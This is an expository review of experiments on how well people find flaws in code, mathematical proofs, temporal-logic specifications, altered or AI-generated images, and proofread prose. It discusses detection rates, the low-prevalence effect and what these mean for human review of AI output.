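### Looking for security flaws

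A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A program can do everything its users want and still contain one, so a reviewer who checks only whether the code works may well approve it.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None of them found all the known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they flagged code, not only in how well they judged it.

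In a 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues found that developers often missed a well-known type of vulnerability when they reviewed code in the ordinary way. Many of those who missed it found it after being warned that it was there, though 60 participants still could not. Everyone who got the warning was also reviewing the code for a second time, which may explain some of the improvement.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 participants to separate groups. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break, and it wrote the user's private details to a log file if the database failed.

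Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one noticed the leak into the log (3%) and seven noticed MD5 (21%). Of the 41 people who were simply told to look for security issues, 19 noticed the leak (46%) and 25 noticed MD5 (61%). The paper reports an eightfold increase in the odds of detection. The share of people who noticed MD5 roughly tripled, and the share who noticed the leak rose from 3% to 46%.

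One sentence of instruction made more difference than any choice of method did in the older experiments. It may have led people to read the relevant lines more closely, or made them quicker to flag anything suspicious. Braz and colleagues counted only whether participants found the two vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how many false alarms came with the improvement.

Two further groups got the same instruction and a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with only seven, all relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, but neither improved results significantly beyond the instruction alone. Most of the instructed people who missed MD5 and explained why said they lacked the knowledge or experience, and an instruction to look for security problems is of little use to someone who doesn't know MD5 is unsafe.

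### Speed, length and order

Software companies began formal code inspections after Michael Fagan of IBM described a method in 1976, in which a small team prepares and then meets to go through the code. The usual advice is to read 100 to 200 lines an hour and stop after two hours. Panko's 2007 paper collects the evidence for this advice, including these figures from a 1991 article by Russell. The last column is the product of the other two.

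| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors who read five times as fast still found about six errors an hour, but in five times as much code. If errors were equally common in all of this code, the share of errors they found fell by 78%. In that case, reading faster would be a poor way to deal with a growing volume of code.

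However, the figures come from working teams, which may have hurried through simple code that had fewer errors to begin with. This would make speed look more harmful than it is. The figures also measure errors found per line, because nobody knew the total number of errors. Panko cites other records in which faster teams also found fewer errors per line, but the size of the effect varies. In data from Weller, teams of three found half as many errors per line when they read 200 or more lines an hour as when they read more slowly. Teams of four found only about a fifth fewer.

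There is less evidence about the effect of length. One article that Panko cites reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller, but he knew of no experiment that had varied size systematically. The database program in Basili and Selby's experiment was more than twice as long as the other two programs in the table and had by far the lowest detection rate. It was also a different kind of program with different errors, so length may not be the reason for the low rate.

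The order of the files can also affect whether reviewers find a defect. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) seeded two unrelated defects in two files and swapped the positions of the files for some of their 106 participants. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. A reviewer with an even chance of finding that defect when its file came first would have about a 26% chance when it came last. The same team looked at 219,476 pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and found that files shown earlier received more comments. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it.

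### Wrong code and missing code

Some errors are much easier to find than others. Basili and Selby's readers found 71% of the errors in calculations, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, and 43% of the errors that sent the program down the wrong path. They found only 21% of the errors in how the program used its stored data, though there were just three of these. Across the three methods, cosmetic errors had the lowest detection rate, at 11%. The programs had only one, a spelling mistake in a message ("word to long"), which an editor would consider easy to find. The programmers may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention, or they may have been reading for meaning and missed the spelling.

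Panko describes a similar spread in Anderson's 2004 spreadsheet experiment with experienced developers. Of the 14 errors, half had detection rates below 40%, and three were below 10%. Fewer than 60% of participants caught even the simplest.

Panko writes that people very rarely detect errors of omission, where the programmer has left something out, especially when the omission comes from misunderstanding the task. A reviewer can check that every line of a program is right and still not notice that the programmer forgot to reject duplicate records, because no line deals with duplicates. Software that scans spreadsheets for errors also has trouble finding omissions, as Panko points out in the 2007 paper, because a developer who forgets a cost item doesn't leave a blank row where it should have been.

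In Basili and Selby's study, however, code readers found 56% of the omissions and 54% of the errors in code that was present, so missing code was no harder for them to notice. But their method required them to compare a specification with their own account of the program. If the specification said that records must be unique and their account didn't mention it, they could see the omission by comparing the two. People who chose their tests from the code had no such help until they had run the tests. They found 39% of the omissions, and in 44% of their sessions they found none.

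The experiment included only ten omissions, so the equal rates for readers may be partly due to chance. Still, the most likely explanation is that missing code is hard to notice when the reviewer has nothing to compare the program with. A good specification makes omissions much easier to notice, unless the specification omits the requirement too.

### Everyday review has other aims

Few companies still inspect code the way Fagan prescribed. In modern code review, a colleague reads a proposed change on screen at a time that suits them and leaves comments, usually without a meeting. Braz and colleagues warn that findings about the older inspections do not apply directly to modern review.

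The purpose of code review has also shifted. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and classified their review comments. Developers and managers said their main reason for review was to find defects. But the comments were less about defects than they expected, and more of them proposed improvements to working code than addressed defects. Review also spread knowledge of the code through the team and produced alternative solutions. For *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made during review. About three quarters concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and the rest concerned what it did.

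That everyday review finds few bugs is therefore poor evidence that people can't find them. Reviewers are partly looking for other things, and the author has often tested the code already, which leaves fewer bugs to find. One participant who received no special instructions and missed the log leak told Braz and colleagues they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but added that they would probably have missed it anyway.

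People in most of the older laboratory experiments knew that their job was to find errors, and they had hours to spend on a program a few pages long. Basili and Selby's participants found half of the errors, but a company's ordinary reviewers will probably find a smaller share of the errors in a change.

### Students and planted errors

It isn't obvious that the detection rates are too low because many of the participants were students. In Basili and Selby's experiment, one group of students found 55% of the errors, another found 40%, and the professionals found 50%, although the groups didn't all work on the same programs. The most experienced professionals found more errors than the others. In a 1993 spreadsheet experiment that Panko describes, however, experienced people were faster but no better at finding errors. Knowledge of the particular flaw seems to matter more than years at work.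 The one uninstructed participant who noticed the leak into the log worked at a bank, whose staff regularly received warnings about this mistake.

A bigger worry is that experimenters may plant errors that are easier or harder to find than real ones, which would raise or lower the detection rate. Natural errors can evidently be easy or hard to find too. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the list tools and the database contained only natural errors, and these programs had the highest and lowest detection rates among the professionals. Using natural errors doesn't completely solve the problem, because an experimenter can only count the ones somebody has already found. That leaves out the errors nobody has noticed, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

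Errors are also unusually common in these experiments. The four programs had about four errors per hundred lines. That is realistic for untested code, in which 2% to 5% of lines contain an error, according to Panko. Repeated rounds of testing reduce this to between 0.1% and 0.3%, which would leave the 365-line database with about one error or none. None of these experiments measured how well people keep looking for errors when errors are rare.

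## Experiments on checking proofs and specifications

In most of the code experiments, every program contained errors and the participants knew it. In experiments on proofs, researchers usually show people a short argument and ask whether it proves a theorem. Some of the arguments do, so researchers can count false alarms as well as missed errors.

The drawback is that a reader who rejects a flawed argument for a bad reason still gets credit. In an experiment by Alcock and Weber, 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason, according to Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*

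### A proof of the wrong statement

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each read four arguments that students had written in an earlier year for the theorem that, for any positive whole number *n*, if *n*² is divisible by 3, then *n* is divisible by 3. Selden and Selden judged that only argument (b) proves the theorem.

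Argument (d) sets *n* = 3*m*, so *n*² = 9*m*² = 3(3*m*²), which is divisible by 3. The algebra is fine apart from a slip in notation, but the argument assumes that *n* is divisible by 3, which is what it was supposed to prove. It proves the converse instead, that if *n* is divisible by 3, then so is *n*².

On first reading, two of the eight students rejected argument (d), four called it a proof and two were unsure. The argument proves the converse of the theorem, and checking that each line follows from the one before doesn't reveal this. Only two students pointed it out, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand. Most of the errors the students noticed in the four arguments were local, such as bad notation.

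These are the students' verdicts on all four arguments.

| | First reading | End of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Sound argument accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Sound argument rejected | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Unsure | 9 of 32 | not allowed |

Selden and Selden say that the students' first verdicts, 46% of them correct, were about as good as chance, but that percentage counts "unsure" as wrong. When the students gave a definite verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23, or 65%, although that is too few verdicts to rule out luck. In every wrong verdict in the table, a student accepted a flawed argument.

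By the end, 81% of the verdicts were correct. The interviewer, who also taught the course, had kept asking questions such as where the *m* in argument (d) came from. Students reading alone would probably have stopped much earlier.

### Mathematicians on the same arguments

Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians and told them that students had written the arguments. Six of the mathematicians finished all four in under ten minutes. All eight rejected (a) and (d). Seven accepted (b), and the eighth rejected it because of its awkward opening.

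They disagreed about (c). Five rejected it, two accepted it, and one couldn't decide. Argument (c) goes straight from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*. This is correct, because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product of two whole numbers must divide at least one of them. The student hadn't mentioned this fact, but all eight mathematicians thought of it. They differed on whether a student on an introductory course could take it for granted.

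Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, used these four arguments and two others with 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, and the students did not. But the mathematicians disagreed about the other three, and split six to six on one involving the number *e*. One mathematician objected that it was unclear which definitions that argument started from.

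Inglis and Alcock also tracked the participants' eye movements. The two groups took about the same time, but students spent 55% of it looking at formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, where most of the logic was, and moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often.

### Missed errors or different standards

Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others saw. Inglis and Alcock reasoned that, if so, two mathematicians who disagreed should quickly agree once they talked. Alternatively, mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof can leave out.

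In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Those who had accepted it usually stuck to their verdict after the researchers showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

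People who overlooked a mistake should change their minds when they see it, so most of this disagreement was probably about standards. But some participants may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given, which would make missed errors look like differences of opinion.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer.

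A written proof is invalid if its conclusion depends on a false step, but mathematicians can reasonably disagree about how many true steps the author should spell out. Proof assistants mostly avoid this disagreement because software has to be able to check every step.

People who grade AI-written proofs also need a standard. In 2026, Scientific American reported on paid experts who spent two days at Harvard grading AI systems' answers to problems that mathematicians had supplied. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is a common standard at mathematics journals. Some answers were still borderline. The exercise tested the AI systems, so it didn't measure how often the graders caught errors.

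### How experts check a step

The mathematicians in Weber's study thought aloud as they read, which gives some idea of how experts check a proof. They also read up to four harder arguments, at about the level of an advanced undergraduate number theory course. On 225 occasions across all the arguments, a mathematician came to a claim they could reasonably judge. They accepted the claim immediately, without comment, 122 times, rejected it 20 times and couldn't decide six times.

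In the other 77 cases, the mathematicians were unsure at first and then convinced themselves. They worked out what amounted to a proof in only 15 of these cases. In 33 they settled for an informal reason, in 19 they relied on examples, and the remaining ten didn't fit a category. One argument included the claim that 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. One mathematician accepted this after calculating that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, but one example can't show that it holds for every even power.

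Checking examples can miss rare failures, just as testing a program on a few inputs can. The mathematicians said their knowledge of numbers guided how they used examples.

It also leaves room for uncertainty. One of the harder arguments was a valid proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, a journal for a broad mathematical audience. None of the eight mathematicians specialised in number theory. Four accepted the proof, and the other four couldn't confirm one of its steps in the time available, whereas a referee might have had weeks.

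Experts also check proofs differently depending on who wrote them. Four of Weber's mathematicians said they would be quicker to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to see why it was right if a colleague had. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* argues that mathematicians often give reputable sources the benefit of the doubt, and often read published proofs to understand the mathematics rather than to check it. Mathematicians might therefore find more errors in an AI system's proof if they read it as they would a student's.

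### Judging a specification in temporal logic

A proof gives reasons that the reader can examine, but a formal specification lists requirements, and the reader has to work out what they allow.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can do this, using signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. Engineers use it to constrain the behaviour of robots. The experiment was based on a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid red agents that stand still. A simple specification for a game with one blue agent might be

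F₍₀,₁₀₎(at flag) ∧ F₍₀,₂₀₎(at home) ∧ G₍₀,₂₀₎(distance from red > 1)

F means "at some point in this period", G means "throughout this period" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires the agent to be at the flag at some point in the first 10 steps, to be at home at some point in the first 20, and to stay more than one square away from every red agent for all 20 steps.

This seems sensible, but suppose the agent starts at home. It has then met the second requirement before it moves. It can walk to the flag and stay there, which satisfies the whole formula and loses the game. To fix this, the first two requirements should become

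F₍₀,₁₀₎(at flag ∧ F₍₀,₁₀₎(at home))

where the second period starts when the agent reaches the flag. People who check the faulty formula by imagining a good plan won't notice the problem, because the good plan satisfies it. They have to look for a bad plan that satisfies it too.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60. Each case gave a starting position and a specification, presented as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. There were three possible answers:

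- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses

Participants received a fixed payment plus 67 cents for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33% on average. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant. However, the scoring was fairly strict, because participants who correctly judged a specification invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

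The direction of the mistakes matters more than the average accuracy, because a safety reviewer most needs to catch specifications that allow blue to lose. Participants usually judged these wrongly, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This would explain a bias towards answering "valid" even if participants placed no trust in a machine.

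Knowing formal methods helped a little, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. But the 13 people who knew the subject were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were only slightly less confident in their wrong answers, so a reviewer's confidence would have been a poor guide to which verdicts needed a second look.

Presenting the specification in English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Simpler specifications didn't produce significantly better results either, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

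Most participants had never used the logic before, and Siu and colleagues point out that even experts may have little practice at checking specifications by hand. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how well a trained engineer would do on a familiar system, but it casts doubt on the claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

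### Misreading "eventually" and "until"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people misunderstand about linear temporal logic, a related language that describes a sequence of states without giving times. Two of the researchers had been at a research talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

They had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions in three more rounds. Two rounds were with students from later years of the same course, and one was with researchers who had used the logic before. These are the shares of wrong answers.

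| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A typical wrong answer was

eventually (Red and next (always (not Red)))

People who write this probably read "eventually" as picking out the first time the light comes on, after which it must stay off. But "eventually" only means that there is some state where the rest of the formula holds. Suppose the light is on, off, on, and then off for good. In the third state, the light is on and never comes on again, so the formula is satisfied, although the light has been on twice. A correct version is

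(not Red) until (Red and next (always (not Red)))

which keeps the light off until the one state where it is on. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this kind of mistake about "eventually".

Students also misunderstood "until". "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on at some point, but about half of the 57 students thought that red could stay on forever.

The lower error rates for translating formulas into English suggest that reading formulas is easier than writing them. But someone who misunderstands "eventually" will probably think the faulty formula is correct when they reread it. A second reviewer who shares the misunderstanding won't help, and software may not either. Greenman and colleagues point out that the checking tool will find no conflict if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

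Their participants also judged whether particular sequences of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that the participants did better than those in their own study, perhaps partly because there were only two possible answers. Even so, one group of students did not give significantly more correct answers than wrong ones for sequences that violated the formula.

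### Inspecting requirements in ordinary language

Many specifications are requirements documents, written in ordinary language for programmers to work from. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect such documents in teams of three. Some students searched however they liked, and some used a checklist. Others followed a scenario, which is a set of steps for finding one class of fault, and each member of a team looked for a different class.

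Students using scenarios found more faults than the others, doing better on the faults their scenario covered and no worse on the rest. Checklists were no better than having no method, and Braz and colleagues later found much the same with security flaws in code. Team meetings brought no net gain, because teams forgot to report about as many faults as they discovered together.

Checklists may fall short because they list what to look for but not how to find it. Scenarios give each reviewer a different procedure, so reviewers should be less likely to miss the same errors.

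### Harder to check, or less familiar?

The percentages from these experiments can't show whether specifications are harder to check than code. The code experiments counted individual errors, and anyone who found one had reason to reject the program. Siu and colleagues' participants had to judge a whole specification, and a single oversight could make their verdict wrong.

Unfamiliarity explains some of the poor results. Researchers made fewer mistakes than students with linear temporal logic, and mathematicians easily rejected flawed arguments that undergraduates had accepted. But unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation, because then the English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment should have helped more. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Vinter and colleagues, in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, often reasoned about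 formal statements with the shortcuts they used for everyday language. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training.

Omissions are also harder to find in a specification than in code, even with practice. Code reviewers can compare the program with its specification, but someone checking the specification has to compare it with what people want, which they may never have written down.

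Reviewers also have to think about everything a specification allows, including behaviour nobody intended. The same is true of code, but a programmer can run code and see what it does. Software could similarly show reviewers examples of the behaviour a specification permits. Siu and colleagues recommend trying this, and also suggest asking people to choose the right specification from several, so that they can't simply approve the only one they see.

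Specifications are therefore probably somewhat harder to check than code of the same length, even for experienced people, though no experiment here compared them directly. Their main advantage is that they are shorter. But the earlier estimate that a ten-part specification has a 92% chance of being right after review assumed that only 2% of the parts were wrong. If 28% were wrong, as with the formulas researchers wrote in Greenman and colleagues' study, and reviewers still found 60% of the errors, the chance would be only about 30%. That is too pessimistic for everyday work, because the study's questions were chosen to expose misunderstandings and the researchers had no software to test their answers. Still, the benefit of reviewing a short specification depends heavily on how often people make mistakes when writing it.

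## Experiments on finding flaws in images and prose

Programs, proofs and specifications are hard to check by reading, but this difficulty is specific to exact artifacts only if people find flaws in images and prose more easily. Many people assume that flaws in images are easier to find, because looking takes so little effort.

### Altered photographs

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed 707 people ten photographs each and asked whether anyone had digitally altered them. Participants worked online and could look for as long as they liked. Half of the photographs were originals. Nightingale had edited the others in one of five ways:

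- airbrushing a person, for example by whitening teeth or removing wrinkles
- adding or removing something, such as a boat on a river
- distorting the geometry, for example by tilting the top of a bridge away from the rest
- making a shadow inconsistent with the others in the scene
- all four at once

Participants classified 66% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 72% of the originals but only 60% of the altered photographs. Their d′ was 0.80, lower than either reviewer's in the earlier example.

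When participants said a photograph was altered, they saw it again under a grid of nine squares and chose the square they thought contained the change. They located 45% of the alterations, while random choices would have located 24%. In a second experiment, 659 people judged a new set of photographs, and everyone had to choose a square, even if they thought the photograph was genuine. They classified 62% of the photographs correctly and located 56% of the alterations, while random choices would have located 17%. If the people who hadn't seen an alteration chose at random, participants saw about 47% of the alterations.

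People were more likely to call a photograph altered when the change was physically impossible than when it was plausible, but they were no more likely to locate an inconsistent shadow than airbrushing or an added object. Nightingale and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo, who used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Nearly everyone noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but people did only slightly better than chance when the inconsistency was subtle. Most viewers would probably miss the lamp post whose shadow is a few degrees off, as assumed in the first section.

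People can fail to notice differences between two scenes, even when the scenes are side by side. Psychologists call this change blindness. Someone who asks an AI system to remove a car from a photograph may therefore not notice that it has also changed a window, even if they compare the result with the original.

### Flaws in AI-generated pictures

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment on a public website, where 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from three AI image generators, and visitors judged whether each image they saw was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, excluding images that over 90% of people got right.

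The researchers then examined the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of people had classified correctly and noted what was wrong with each. Three kinds of flaw were common. Functional flaws are objects or details that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and an overlong neck, and stylistic flaws include waxy skin and the look of a film still. Many images had more than one kind.

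| Kind of flaw in the image | Average accuracy | Share of images near chance (40% to 60% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 64.1% | 32.8% |
| Anatomical | 65.0% | 21.4% |
| Stylistic | 64.9% | 22.4% |

Average accuracy was almost the same for all three, but accuracy was close to chance on a third of the images with functional flaws, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Seeing that a guitar couldn't be played takes more specialized knowledge than noticing that a hand has the wrong number of fingers. Finding a functional flaw is closer to reading a program than to judging a picture, because the viewer has to work out whether the object would function.

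Viewers may also be looking in the wrong place. Functional flaws appeared in 59% of the hardest images, but visitors mentioned them in only 21% of their comments, compared with 61% for anatomy. The comparison is rough because an AI model sorted the comments, which also covered easier images. *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people were asked to mark traces of AI in fake pictures. About 70% of their marks were on a human subject, and most of those were on faces or hands.

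Kamali and colleagues also varied how long people could look. People recognised 72% of the AI images in one second, 77% in five seconds and 82% in 20 seconds. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the improvement over guessing came in the first second. This supports part of Karpathy's claim about looking, since nobody could learn much about a program in one second. But most people still misjudged 43% of the AI images after one second, compared with 17% when they had unlimited time. Accuracy on functional flaws improved most with time, by 18%, compared with 11% for the other two kinds.

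All of these figures depend on which images the researchers chose. They had generated over 3,000 and kept those that didn't look fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images and generated at least 11 more from each one's prompt, without filtering them. The chosen images were harder to recognise as fake than 84% of the unfiltered ones. This is a small-scale example of the selection effect described in the theoretical section, since one group of people removed the images with flaws it could see and the next group was left with flaws that were harder to see. The images date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators probably leave fewer visible flaws.

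### Edits inside a real photograph

AI systems can also replace a selected part of a photograph, which is called inpainting. Most current systems do this by compressing and rebuilding the whole picture, which slightly changes even the parts that nobody asked them to edit.

For *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu made a second version of each edited picture by pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside the edit. They asked 153 people whether individual pictures were real or AI-edited. Participants were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of the edits with restored surroundings. The edited part was identical in both versions, so people had recognized some of the ordinary edits by changes outside it. The drop came mostly from pictures of faces, where it was 15.5 percentage points, compared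 with an insignificant 0.6 points for indoor scenes without faces.

Participants flagged 56.2% of the restored edits but only 28.4% of the real photographs, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Nebioglu and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they take 56.2% to mean that people were close to guessing. The d′ was 0.73, not much lower than for Nightingale and colleagues' first set of photographs.

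| Pictures | Fakes flagged | Real photographs wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | 60% | 28% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | 65% | 42% | 0.56 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | about 1.35 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, ordinary edits | 64% | 28% | 0.92 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, restored surroundings | 56% | 28% | 0.73 |

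The figure for Kamali and colleagues is calculated from their averages. People did best on fully artificial pictures, which have more places where something can look odd than a photograph with one edit. Participants in the second experiment in the table found more of the fakes than those in the first, but only because they flagged more items overall, both real and fake.

### Whether a picture is fake and whether it is good enough

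Participants in these experiments judge whether a picture is genuine, which art directors usually don't need to know. This task treats the picture as an exact artifact, because a photograph is unaltered only if every part of it is, so one impossible guitar string is enough to expose a fake. Someone choosing a picture for a concert poster can notice the same string and still use the picture.

The two judgments can also conflict. Kamali and colleagues define photorealism as people's inability to tell an AI image from a photograph. An image could be perfectly photorealistic and still be dull, or show a violin on a poster that needed a guitar. A genuine photograph can be out of focus. Whitening someone's teeth makes a photograph less authentic, but the person in it may think it an improvement.

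The experiments show that people often can't see what is wrong with a picture, even when they are looking for it and have plenty of time, but they don't measure how often reviewers approve pictures that are unfit for their purpose. That rate is probably lower than the 40% of altered photographs that Nightingale and colleagues' participants missed, since a flaw that a careful reviewer can't see will rarely bother anyone else. Pictures used as evidence in court are an exception, because an invisible change to one can matter as much as a wrong symbol in a program.

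### When flaws are rare

Radiologists search images for tumours and airport screeners search them for weapons, but nearly all the images they see contain neither. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that this rarity itself makes people miss what they are looking for. People missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

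The low-prevalence effect comes mainly from a change in how readily people flag things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

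Some of this shift is reasonable, because a vague shape is less likely to be a weapon when one bag in a hundred contains one than when half do. But missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention as they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

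If reviewers of AI output behaved like Wolfe and colleagues' searchers, improving the AI would reduce the number of errors that survive review by a smaller factor than it reduced the AI's error rate. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs had one, and three if only ten did. The error rate would fall by a factor of 50, but the number of surviving errors by a factor of only about twelve. If the AI also produced twelve times as much work, about as many errors would survive as before. Reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors even if the remaining ones were no subtler.

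A particular kind of error can be very rare even if errors in general are not. In a study by Mitroff's team, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who often sees missing input checks might likewise overlook a flaw that turns up once in a thousand changes.

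Whether any of this happens in code review depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some studies of road hazards and blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. In some categorization tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to include doubtful examples of a category as clear ones become rare. Code reviewers often learn of a missed error much later or never, so as code improves, they might flag trivial problems more often rather than miss serious ones more often.

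The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and single letters. None involved reviewing a program or a passage of prose. The closest test on text is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human*, in which people did simulated clerical work with 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This extends the low-prevalence effect to a task that involves reading, although recognising a malicious email is quite different from following an argument or a loop. The effect is plausible for code but still needs testing.

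### Proofreading

Some errors in prose take more understanding to notice than others. A reader can spot a misspelling such as "systim" from the word alone. If a writer types "form" instead of "from", the reader has to follow the sentence to notice, because "form" is also a word. A false date can appear in a sentence with no other errors, so the reader has to know the right date or look it up.

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested how well readers catch errors that need the first two kinds of reading. They gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore, adapted from Wikipedia, with 60 errors added. Forty were misspellings with one wrong vowel, ten were repeated words ("but but") and ten were missing words. Three groups of students received different instructions, and the table gives their average detection rates.

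| | Find errors and understand the text (71 students) | Find errors (52 students) | Understand the text, and circle any errors noticed (49 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 83% | 84% | 71% |
| Repeated words | 48% | 54% | 31% |
| Missing words | 52% | 57% | 34% |

Even students whose only priority was finding errors missed almost half of the repeated and missing words. These errors involve no misspelled words, and a reader who knows what the sentence should say can easily fill in a missing word without noticing. Spelling checkers now catch most misspellings, so most of the errors left for human proofreaders are harder to spot.

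The students in the last column probably did better than ordinary readers would. Harris and Perfetti left out fourteen others in that group who circled nothing. Counting them as having found no errors lowers the detection rate for misspellings from 71% to about 55%.

People also missed more misspellings in words they could predict. In the first group, they found about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% in less predictable ones. For instance, they were slightly more likely to overlook "systim" after "solar" than after "cosmos". Harris and Perfetti suggest that readers identify an expected word faster and look at it less carefully. Language models rarely misspell words, but they write by predicting what comes next, so their errors may often appear in sentences that read as people expect.

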